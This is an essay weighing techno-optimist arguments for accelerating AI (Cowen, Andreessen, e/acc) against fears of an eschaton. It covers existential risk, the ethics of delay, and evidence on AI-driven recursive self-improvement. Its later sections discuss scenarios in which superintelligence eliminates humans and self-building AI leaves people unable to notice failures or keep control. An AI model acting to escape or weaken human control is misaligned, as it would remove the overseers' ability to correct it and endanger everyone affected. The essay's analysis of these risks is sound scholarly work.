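# Techno-Optimism, the Moral Case for Accelerating Technology, and the Fear of an Approaching Eschaton

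## What do techno-optimism and the eschaton mean?

Techno-optimism is the view that technology brings much more good than bad, or will if people make the right choices. Many techno-optimists conclude that there is a moral duty to accelerate technology, which means making it arrive sooner than it otherwise would. Others fear that the same progress is bringing on an eschaton, a sudden event that ends or permanently transforms human history. Today both camps argue mostly about artificial intelligence, especially superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

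The camps have more in common than their tone suggests. Plenty of people in each think superintelligence would matter more than almost anything else humans have made. Many of them argue in utilitarian terms, asking how much welfare each course of action would bring and to whom, and often they make the same calculation with different estimates.

### Three claims inside techno-optimism

An advocate of technology may be claiming that it has been good for people so far, that it will continue to be good, or that people ought to speed up its development. The first claim needs historical evidence, the second needs a forecast, and the third needs a moral argument.

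Techno-optimism's claim about the past is the easiest to defend. According to Oxford University Press' *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, optimists hold that people are much better off today than ever before, largely because of technological innovation, though they admit that some technologies did harm. Their critics accept that living conditions have improved, but question whether people are *much* better off than their ancestors. They also doubt the optimists' forecast, which relies on "techno-fixes", new inventions that repair the damage done by old ones.

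Even a very good record gives the forecast only limited support. When an invention harms some people, others can notice the damage and repair it. An invention that killed everyone would leave nobody to repair the damage, so a long run of successful repairs is poor evidence about that kind of invention.

A good forecast also doesn't establish a duty to hurry. Suppose a vaccine is certain to arrive in ten years and do good. Whether anyone should push to have it in eight depends on how many people would die in the two years between, what the push would cost, and whether it would mean skipping safety trials. The duty can also exist without the optimism, since someone gloomy about technology in general may still want better detection of new diseases as soon as possible. In public argument, people often make the three claims together. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, for example, the venture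 capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) moves from the past successes of electric lighting and vaccines to the claim that more technology can solve any material problem, and then to the claim that slowing AI down will lead to deaths.

A person can also judge each technology separately rather than take a position on technology in general. This attitude is called "critical" in Oxford University Press's textbook. Someone who holds it can urgently want malaria vaccines without wanting to hurry the development of superintelligence.

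Uncertainty complicates the definition further. The philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. Königs (2022) objects in *What is Techno-Optimism?* that someone who firmly expects technology to make the world much better is plainly an optimist, even if she has no opinion on the world's overall balance of good and bad. But he also finds "technology makes things better" too crude, because people seldom know what a technology will do and have at best a rough idea of the possible outcomes and their likelihoods. He proposes that a techno-optimist thinks the range of possible outcomes, taken as a whole, is favourable, meaning that people should prefer the technology's arrival to things as they are.

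Königs tests the proposal on a technology with roughly an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Someone who believes those figures thinks the technology will *probably* turn out well, but Königs still counts her as a pessimist about it. That seems right, since someone who called himself optimistic about AI because it had only a 20% chance of destroying civilization would sound as if he were joking.

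The example is easy because 20% is so high. Königs then asks how small the risk of extinction would have to be before people should welcome superintelligent AI, and he leaves the question open. He points out that even people who knew the exact odds would still have to decide whether those odds were good enough. Königs defines optimism by comparing a technology's arrival with the status quo, but an accelerationist has to compare its arrival soon with its arrival later, so someone could be an optimist about superintelligence in his sense and still prefer to wait thirty years for it.

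### The eschaton, hoped for and feared

"Eschaton" comes from the Greek *eschatos*, "last". The theologian C. Dodd coined the word in 1935, according to Dictionary.com's entry *eschaton*. In theology it means the final age, when history is completed. God judges humanity and defeats evil, the righteous enter eternal blessedness, and in some traditions a new heaven and a new earth come into being. Eschatology is the study of these last things, which in the Judeo-Christian tradition are usually death, judgement, heaven and hell, according to the political theorist Elke Schwarz in *Conjuring the End* (2025).

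Believers have looked forward to the end at some times and dreaded it at others, because it could bring either heaven or hell. Mühling writes in *The Last Judgment* that the first Christians wanted the judgment to come because they expected Christ to return with it. One of their earliest prayers, *maranatha*, means "our Lord, come". Later Christians mostly feared the judgment, and Mühling sees this change in paintings. Eastern Orthodox icons show Christ the judge with open hands, ready to embrace the saints. In Hieronymus Bosch's triptych, the judgment is as violent as hell, and there are fewer people in paradise than in hell.

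In the secular sense used here, which keeps the religious idea of finality but leaves out God, an eschaton is any sudden event that ends or permanently transforms human history. A financial crash doesn't qualify because its effects pass. Industrialization changed life permanently, but it took generations, so people could adjust their laws and habits along the way. An asteroid that killed everyone would qualify, as would a machine that, within a few years, ended disease and ageing and made human labour unnecessary, though few people would think to use the same word for both.

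AI is now the usual candidate for bringing about the eschaton because people can imagine it either saving humanity or ending it. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that intelligence greater than human would bring a "singularity", a break with all past evolution and a runaway process beyond hope of control. Herzfeld, in *Theology and Technology*, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects the outcome to be either extremely good or extremely bad: superintelligent machines might solve humanity's problems, or they might eliminate humans altogether. Herzfeld compares the hopeful version to religious millenarianism, the belief in an imminent age of blessedness. Schwarz sees the same pattern in both the hopeful and the fearful camps, and she distrusts both because each has investors who profit when the public believes that AI will decide the future. The political philosopher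 Eric Voegelin had already accused modern political movements of trying to bring about the Christian end of history by worldly means. These criticisms concern why people hold such beliefs, and the beliefs may still be true.

### Existential risk and the people who count

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives his definition, which covers any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human extinction is the obvious example, but the definition also includes outcomes that people survive, such as a worldwide totalitarian state that nobody could ever overthrow.

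Extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that if humans lasted as long as physics allows, their eventual end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions.

Existential catastrophes and eschatons overlap but are not the same. If superintelligence made everyone healthy, rich and free within a decade, that would be an eschaton but not a catastrophe. A slide over two centuries into permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, but too slow to be an eschaton. People disagree about a third case, in which machines replace humans and flourish for a billion years. Humans would be extinct, but intelligent life that began on Earth would continue, so it is unclear whether this meets Bostrom's definition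 of an existential catastrophe. Some posthumanists, as Herzfeld describes them, regard superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution and would welcome it, while most people would presumably call this outcome the end of the world.

How bad extinction would be depends on whose welfare counts. Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, counting everyone who will ever live. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. If people are never born, that is worse for no one, so the economic models based on this view count only people already alive.

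These two views can differ greatly on how bad extinction would be. About eight billion people are alive now. We can assume, purely for illustration, that another 800 billion will live if humanity survives, and count every life equally, regardless of how much of it has already been lived. Extinction tomorrow would then be a loss of eight billion lives on the person-affecting view and 808 billion on the total utilitarian view. For a total utilitarian, even a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of just over eight billion lives. That is about as bad as the certain death of everyone now alive, followed by a recovery in which all 800 billion future people are still born. And 800 billion may be an underestimate. Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* to conclude that, on many theories of value, even a relatively small cut in existential risk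 has enormous expected value.

There are positions between the two. One objection to Bostrom's conclusion, recorded in Effective Altruism Concepts' *existential risks*, is that people have a special responsibility to those alive now, but not to those not yet born. Someone who believes this can still give future people some weight, though less than the living, and her view of extinction will depend on how much.

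### A bet on income

Bostrom's "expected value" is a weighted average. To find the expected utility of a choice, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Utility here means how good an outcome is for the person, not how much money it brings.

Suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year, and somebody offers her a coin toss that will fix her income for life. She gets $90,000 a year if the coin lands heads and $10,000 if it lands tails. She has no savings and cannot insure herself. The average of the two incomes is $50,000, $10,000 more than she earns now, so if every dollar were worth the same to her, she should take the bet.

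But extra money usually loses value as one has more of it. An additional $10,000 transforms the life of someone living on $10,000 and makes little difference to a millionaire. A simple way to build this in is to suppose that every doubling of income does her the same amount of good, whether it takes her from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $40,000 to $80,000. Call the good done by one doubling one unit. Heads multiplies her income by 2.25, a little more than a doubling, and is worth about 1.17 units. Tails cuts her income to a quarter, which is two halvings, and costs her 2 units. So the expected change in her utility is

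½ × 1.17 − ½ × 2 ≈ −0.4

and she turns the bet down. She would in fact turn it down even if refusing meant a pay cut to $31,000, because on these assumptions the toss is worth exactly as much to her as a certain $30,000. To tempt her while tails still meant $10,000, heads would have to pay more than $160,000.

Economists call this risk aversion: preferring a safer option to a gamble that is as good or better on average. No timidity or muddle is needed to produce it. The woman is maximizing her expected utility, and her caution about money follows entirely from the fact that the dollars she might win are worth less to her than the dollars she might lose. (Whether people ought to be cautious about welfare itself, over and above this, is a harder matter.)

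If the two incomes stay the same and only the odds change, she will accept the bet once the chance of the bad outcome falls below about 37%. A man on the same salary who values every dollar equally will accept it below 62.5%. Between those figures he accepts and she declines, though they agree on all the facts and neither has made a mistake. Königs asks the same kind of question about superintelligence, namely how high the chance of extinction can be before the bet is no longer worth taking. In this case, though, one person's decision to bet commits everybody else.

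### Where the disagreement lies

Most arguments about acceleration depend on how likely a catastrophe is, how large the benefits are, whose welfare counts, and how much risk is acceptable.

The likelihood of a catastrophe and the size of the benefits are questions of fact, at least in principle, though they concern the future and the evidence is thin. Effective Altruism Concepts reports some critics' objection that existential risks are so unlikely and so poorly understood that money does more good elsewhere. One can accept this objection and still agree with Bostrom about how terrible extinction would be. Doubts about the benefits, by contrast, weaken the case for acceleration, because if superintelligence would bring only modest improvements that were coming anyway, hardly any risk would be worth taking to have it sooner.

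No measurement will settle whose welfare counts. Two people might agree that superintelligence has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a 98% chance of giving everyone now alive many more healthy years. One of them cares only about people already living, most of whom will be dead within several decades if nothing changes, so she may accept the 2% risk. The other is thinking of 800 billion people not yet born. He may ask why humanity shouldn't wait until the risk is smaller, if the healthy years are coming anyway.

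People who agree on everything else can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, as in the coin toss. But that bet was over income, and the loser still had $10,000 a year to live on. How far the same reasoning applies to a bet that might leave no one alive depends on how much one values being alive compared with being richer, and people who write about acceleration put very different numbers on that.

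## Why might faster technology be a moral duty?

The usual argument against waiting is that people will die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die each day, or some 62 million a year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million for 2025. If a new technology would prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay means that about 620,000 people die who would have lived. Nobody can identify these people, because death records don't show who would have been saved by a treatment that didn't exist yet, but that is hardly a reason to care about them less.

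The figure is the same even if the technology spreads slowly, because slow spread changes when the extra deaths happen, not how many there are. Suppose the technology takes ten years to reach everyone, so that it prevents 62,000 deaths in its first year, 124,000 in its second, and 620,000 a year from the tenth year on. If it starts a year late, it prevents 62,000 fewer deaths in each of those ten years, for a total of 620,000.

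The sum depends on some assumptions. It counts every death equally, although a malaria vaccine that saves a small child gives her decades, and a heart drug may give a man of ninety only a few months. It assumes that nothing else would have saved the same people. It also assumes that the late version is no better than the early one, which people who want more testing deny. Still, if a technology would save lives, delaying it means that people die who could have been saved, and anyone who wants to wait needs a reason good enough to justify those deaths. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written about how much disease AI could end.

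### Small differences in growth

Delay also leaves people poor, and the losses compound. Over a century, income multiplies about 7 times at 2% annual growth and about 19 times at 3%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in a single year, but after a hundred years the slower-growing country would have only the income the faster-growing one reached in year 67.

A delay does less damage than permanently slower growth. If the country growing at 3% stopped growing for ten years and then resumed at 3%, it would end the century about 14 times richer than it began. Without the pause it would be about 19 times richer, and with 2% growth throughout, about 7 times. So anyone who claims that holding back a technology would impoverish our descendants has to say whether it would delay growth or permanently lower its rate.

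In his book *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Tyler Cowen bases a moral argument on compound growth. His 2019 summary for Cato Unbound notes that South Korea in the early 1960s was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa. He also calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's living standards. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth* explains that Cowen illustrates compound growth with the economist Frank Knight's imaginary Crusonia plant, which grows larger every season from its own seeds.

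Cowen starts from the problem that most policies help some people and hurt others, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh the gains against the losses. He argues that the weighing is easy when the difference in wealth is very large. Almost everyone would be better off living in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, or in the Denmark of today than in the Denmark of 1930. If a much richer society is better for nearly everyone, he reasons, people should make the choices that raise growth over the long run, since those choices lead to such a society. He adds that welfare should not count for less just because it comes later, so a benefit to people a century from now can justify effort today.

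Cowen's measure of wealth, which he calls "Wealth Plus", includes leisure and the state of the environment as well as GDP. He isn't a utilitarian, and he concedes that utilitarians have only modest reasons to want comfortable people to become richer. The coin-toss example shows why. Income doubles about 2.9 times in a century of 2% growth and about 4.3 times in a century of 3% growth. The faster growth makes final income more than two and a half times as high, but if every doubling does the same amount of good, it does only about 50% more good. Cowen thinks the case for growth is much stronger for people who also value creativity, discovery and tolerance for their own sake, because he believes rich societies have more of them.

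He also limits the principle. People must not violate absolute human rights in pursuit of growth, though he admits he says little about what those rights are. Growth must also be sustainable, so he wants governments to supply public goods such as environmental protection. He supports redistribution where it helps growth, as programmes against malnutrition do, and opposes it where it does damage. He also thinks economists' knowledge is limited. The best growth policy on offer might have a 2% chance of being right when each of its rivals has 1%, so he thinks its supporters should not be dogmatic.

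A review from the Cato Institute challenges the starting point with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that, under realistic conditions, no rule can turn everybody's preferences into one consistent ranking for society. If so, people can't be expected to agree on what belongs in Wealth Plus. Cowen can reply that he relies only on gaps so wide that nearly everyone ranks them the same way. That works for comparing Denmark with Burkina Faso, but it helps less in choosing between a policy that brings slightly more growth and one that brings slightly cleaner rivers. The economist Robin Hanson raises a different doubt in his review, also titled *Stubborn Attachments*. He observes that most people behave as if they care little about the distant future, and that such preferences can be consistent, so an argument about the income of our great-great-grandchildren may not move them.

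Cowen thinks the weakest point in his argument is that progress may not last, so that societies rise and then fall back. He also grants that growth may be bad for animals because of factory farming. The most important limit for AI is one he acknowledged in a talk. According to the notes in the Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, he accepts that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long time scales, and he intends his model for shorter ones. Anyone who uses Cowen's argument to support hurrying superintelligence therefore has to show that the growth would be sustainable, which includes showing that it wouldn't end in extinction.

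### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen drops most of these limits. He holds that everything good is "downstream of growth" and names only three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are finite, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever. Even if one accepts all this, it shows only that people need new technology of some kind, not which technologies they should build or how fast. He also blames a sixty-year campaign of demoralization on ideas including "sustainability", which is half of Cowen's principle, and "existential risk".

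Andreessen's best argument about motives comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. The rest goes to everyone else, and Andreessen infers that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of roughly 50 to 1. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks inventors keep most of the gains. But the figure is an average of past innovations, and it doesn't rule out harm. A company may capture a small share of the good its product does and also pay for only a small share of the damage, in which case it has too little reason either to invent useful things or to make them safe.

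Andreessen is ambivalent about how dramatic the future will be. He denies being a utopian and writes that change happens only a little at a time. But he also expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will raise human abilities to unimagined heights, and he wants to drive both intelligence and energy "to infinity". He is confident that markets and inventors will correct mistakes as they go. That is easier to believe if change is gradual, because a takeoff would give people less time to notice what was going wrong.

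Andreessen has a real example of the harm caution can do. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear power plants by the year 2000, and the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have shown it to be safe. If he is right, caution deprived Americans of decades of clean energy. He goes much further with AI, writing that any slowing of it will lead to deaths it would have prevented, and that these deaths are "a form of murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* treats this as a claim about regulation, but his words cover any slowing, including a company's own decision to test a model for another six months.

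### Is delay a kind of killing?

Murder normally means killing someone intentionally and without justification. An official who delays an AI system for a year of safety tests doesn't kill anyone in the ordinary sense or want anyone to die. In his encyclopedia article *Killing and letting die* (2001), the philosopher James Rachels notes that people who give nothing to famine relief may feel a little guilty but don't think of themselves as murderers.

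Rachels didn't think that settled the matter. His best-known argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, compares two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Most people think Jones is as bad as Smith. Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and that when a killing seems worse, something else about it must be the reason.

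This gives Andreessen only limited support, because both men want the boy dead, and the official with the safety tests doesn't want anyone to die. Other philosophers also doubt that one pair of cases can settle the matter. Warren Quinn thinks it takes much more to justify overriding the right not to be harmed than the right to be helped. He also allows that letting someone die without justification may be as bad as killing someone without justification. So Andreessen could be right that a delay that let 620,000 people die for nothing was as bad as murder. But he would have to show that the delay was pointless, and calling it murder assumes that it was.

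He has a better reply, which is that a government that bans an AI model stops other people from helping, like someone who holds back a lifeguard, and this is more than a failure to help. Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, treats preventing a rescue as a category of its own. He argues that it does harm and infringes the victim's right not to be interfered with, yet he thinks it is morally equivalent to letting someone die. If Hanser is right, even an outright ban is less serious than killing.

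It also matters how far the aid has progressed. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) proposes that a person who withdraws aid kills if the aid was already working and could have continued without her. If it was still in progress and needed more from her, she only lets the victim die. On this view, someone who switched off an AI system that was already keeping patients alive by itself might well be killing them, but a company that shelves its own half-finished model is not killing anyone, because the model isn't protecting anyone yet.

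Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Andreessen could join them and insist that a preventable death is equally bad however it comes about. But then people who hurry AI's release would be answerable for the deaths it causes, which would count as much as deaths from delay. If he keeps the ordinary distinction, releasing a machine that kills people looks worse than failing to release one that would have saved lives. On either view, he can't weigh deaths from delay more heavily than deaths from haste.

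A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a year's delay costs 620,000 lives, and that its only benefit is to reduce the chance that AI will kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. Counting each life equally, the delay is worth it if it reduces that chance by more than about 1 in 13,000. If AI would prevent 10% of all deaths rather than 1%, the reduction has to be more than about 1 in 1,300. These are small numbers, but a delay that doesn't make AI any safer fails the test however large the danger is. (The answer would change if one counted years of life instead of lives, or included people not yet born, and some utilitarians go on to count those who might have lived around other stars.)

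Many of AI's faults, however, can be found and corrected in use. If a program that reads medical scans makes a mistake in one scan out of ten thousand, doctors can discover and correct it, and their patients benefit in the meantime. Andreessen's complaint is strongest for products of that sort and weakest for a system whose first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it.

### What an optimist has to show

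Even without the talk of murder, Andreessen needs to establish that technology does far more good than harm. John Danaher's account of techno-optimism helps show how much of this he has established. Danaher finds four premises in techno-optimist arguments: *facts* about what has happened or will happen, *values* by which to judge them, an *evaluation* that the good outweighs the bad by those values, and a reason to think that *technology* is largely responsible.

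Andreessen's facts are mostly about the past, and many of them are sound. Electric light and vaccines, for instance, did what he credits them with. But facts about the future are harder to establish, as Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist* points out, especially about technology several decades away. Andreessen mostly assumes that the old pattern will continue. He holds that technology drives wages up, for instance, and cites three centuries of history as proof. But throughout those centuries there was plenty of work that only people could do, and people worried about very capable AI question whether that will remain true.

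His values are abundance, strength, adventure and a larger population. A reader who cares most about equality or wild animals could accept every fact in the manifesto and remain unpersuaded. His evaluation is even weaker, because he lists problems that technology solved and almost none that it made worse. Danaher also discusses a "treadmill critique", which holds that people get used to each improvement and soon want the next, so technology doesn't keep making their lives better. This is a fair worry about faster phones, but it seems much less convincing about vaccines, since a child who survives measles has gained something real even if she never thinks about it.

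The technology premise is also open to doubt. A vaccine saves nobody until someone pays for it, ships it and persuades parents to bring their children to a clinic. Andreessen gives markets much of the credit for progress. Cowen thinks that in most settings people can best help the distant future by investing in good institutions and norms. If they are right, some countries would gain more from better courts or hospitals than from getting the next invention two years sooner. Danaher himself finds strong techno-optimism hard to justify, and defends a modest version in which the outcome depends on what people choose to do.

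### e/acc and the "will of the universe"

Some accelerationists don't start from human welfare. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. Two months later, he and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, explained the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Andreessen lists both among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

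The founders of e/acc begin with physics. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that when energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture and use up more of that energy, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. The founders take this to mean that the universe favours whatever captures energy and spreads. They regard life as one result and evolution as a special case. Next they add intelligence, because it lets living things find resources faster, and then capitalism, which they see as a kind of intelligence belonging to a whole civilization. They aim to help the process along, following what they call the "will of the universe".

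The founders draw their politics from evolution. The biologist Ronald Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. By analogy, they want many competing companies and ideas, and they oppose central control, which they think reduces variety and relies on models far too simple for a whole society. They also have no special loyalty to human bodies. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to move to non-biological forms in order to spread to the stars.

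The physics doesn't show that anyone ought to accelerate technology. Dissipative adaptation is a hypothesis, and even if true, it would only describe what tends to happen. People would still have to decide whether they wanted it to happen. One reader of the *Notes* illustrated this with a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to feed younger living things. The doctor might be right about the nitrogen cycle, but she would still want the treatment. The theory also doesn't make acceleration the natural choice, since a society that regulates AI obeys the laws of thermodynamics as much as one that doesn't.

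Evolution is no better as a moral guide. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, including antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Variety helps a population adapt because unsuccessful variants die out while others survive, so the analogy supports experiments whose failures stay local, but not one that might kill the whole population. Vitalik Buterin shares the enthusiasm for technology, but his alternative, d/acc, favours the kinds that protect people.

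The case against central planning doesn't depend on physics. Officials often know too little to steer a complicated economy, and a clumsy rule can block useful inventions that nobody has thought of yet. But this is a practical argument, and how well it applies depends on the rule. It would be much stronger against a ban on all large AI models than against a requirement to report accidents.

E/acc's founders need to add a value to reach a duty to accelerate. They come close to stating one when they say that clinging to the human form is a mistake *if* one wants more intelligence in the universe. Someone who does want that has a reason to want AI soon, but it is a different reason from the 620,000 deaths, and the two can conflict. If machines replaced everyone now alive and filled the galaxy, e/acc's founders could count that as a success, but Andreessen, who insists that the machines work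 for us, presumably could not.

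## Why do some people expect a sudden transformation, and how strong is the evidence?

The "intelligence takeoff" that Andreessen looks forward to is an old idea. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design something better than itself, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good assumed this process would repeat, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on.

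People now use the term for the very fast AI progress that would follow if AI systems did the work of improving AI. A system that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at law would be enough to start this, so it would not require a machine that outperformed everyone at everything.

### A loop that may fade or grow

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern version of this process, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to add to the workforce that does it. The larger workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it again. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It concentrates on software because a company can put an improved program to work on research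 almost at once, whereas better chips have to wait for factories. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If AI systems matched human experts and cost no more to run than today's systems, one company's existing computers could do the work of millions.

But research also gets harder over time, because people make the easy discoveries first. In fields such as computer chips, farming and medicine, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because AI can speed up AI research without setting off an explosion if the difficulty of the problems grows faster than the workforce.

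Suppose that AI does all the research, and that whenever its software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do research twice as fast. The first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If the second doubling needs three times as much research as the first, it will take 18 months. If it needs only one and a half times as much, it will take nine months.

| | Each doubling needs 3 times as much research as the last | Each needs 2 times as much | Each needs 1.5 times as much |
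|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 18 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Third | 27 months | 12 months | about 7 months |
| Fourth | about 40 months | 12 months | about 5 months |
| First ten together | 113 years | 10 years | under 4 years |

AI improves itself in all three columns, and after ten doublings the software is about a thousand times as efficient, but progress speeds up only in the last column.

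Economists usually ask how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If the answer is more than one, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's estimates, derived from the history of three subfields of AI, range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the true figure stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

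The last column of the table can't continue forever, because it fits infinitely many doublings into four years, which no physical process could do. Ord argues that such runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can now take three months or more. If no doubling could take less than three months, the last column would settle at four doublings a year. That isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense, but software would still become 16 times as efficient every year, which would be hard to regulate.

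### Has the loop started?

In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading figures in the AI industry believed machines had begun to accelerate their own evolution. That condition is easy to meet, since it holds in every column of the table, including the one that takes 113 years.

Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. According to Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In September the company reported that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March. "Leads" means that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. The rise is striking, but Anthropic made the measurements itself, using its own models to rate the work.

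Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Code output doesn't measure this either. Anthropic's engineers merge roughly eight times as many lines a day as they did in 2024, but The Decoder calls the real gain in productivity unclear. The people who check the code have become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report, and found it weak evidence about risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

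To find out which column of the table describes the world, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies added no more people or computers. They measure a model's capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of the software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They also assume that each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles the amount of research done, which is roughly 15% more research per point.

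They then estimate the real figure. In early 2025 nobody could show that AI made engineers more productive. Models have since gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers say that Claude now makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. At that rate, doubling the software's efficiency yields only about one and a half times as much research, so the loop exists but weakens, and each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before.

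Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. They also think the gain per point has been rising as models improve, so the 9% estimate may already be out of date. The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate, because it rests on their assumption that one doubling of research effort produces one doubling of efficiency. Ho and Whitfill's highest figure, 1.9 doublings, would lower the threshold to about 8%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself if the two measures are comparable. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

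Chan and colleagues also believe that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham's group for this, so their agreement isn't an independent measurement.

### What might hold it back

Researchers test new ideas by running experiments, which take computing power. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest AI models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, however many artificial researchers there are. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments sometimes predict what will happen in large models, and better methods might make them predict more. Data could also run short, especially in fields like biology, where a machine has to wait for laboratory results to check its answers.

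AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, training will still need at least half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress is rapid until it depends on something AI is bad at.

They also separate narrow abilities from broad ones. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, mathematics and much of AI research. An explosion confined to those tasks would fall short of an eschaton. It might produce major new theorems, which would matter a great deal to mathematicians, but few new medicines.

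Forecasts differ widely. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI's "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

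The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Clark and the panel could both be right, because a system might build its successor without being able to do a good barrister's job. But if AI then took another twenty years to do that job, "explosion" would be a poor description of its progress. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

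### Why suddenness matters

People have usually made technology safe by fixing it after it fails. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner to carry paying passengers, broke up in the air, killing everyone on board. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water, pressurised it repeatedly until it split, and traced the crashes to metal fatigue. Engineers then designed stronger cabins. Learning from crashes in this way has made flying very safe, but only after a terrible loss of life.

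The method requires time as well as survivors. If engineers take two years to find and repair a serious fault, and a new generation of machines arrives every two years, the repair comes one generation late. If a new generation arrives every three months, the repair comes eight generations late. By then the fault may no longer matter, and the newest machines may have different ones.

An intelligence explosion would also bring the benefits sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes decades of scientific progress arriving within years or months, including medical advances that greatly extend healthy life. Whether protection could keep up with danger depends on the technology. In computer security, AI can speed up both attack and defence. But Chan and colleagues note that a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. Because of those steps,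 the vaccine would still arrive months after the virus even if AI designed both in an afternoon.

Rapid development could also leave fewer people able to notice when something is wrong, because as AI takes over its own development, fewer people will do the work that teaches them how the systems fail. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that having AI fully build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

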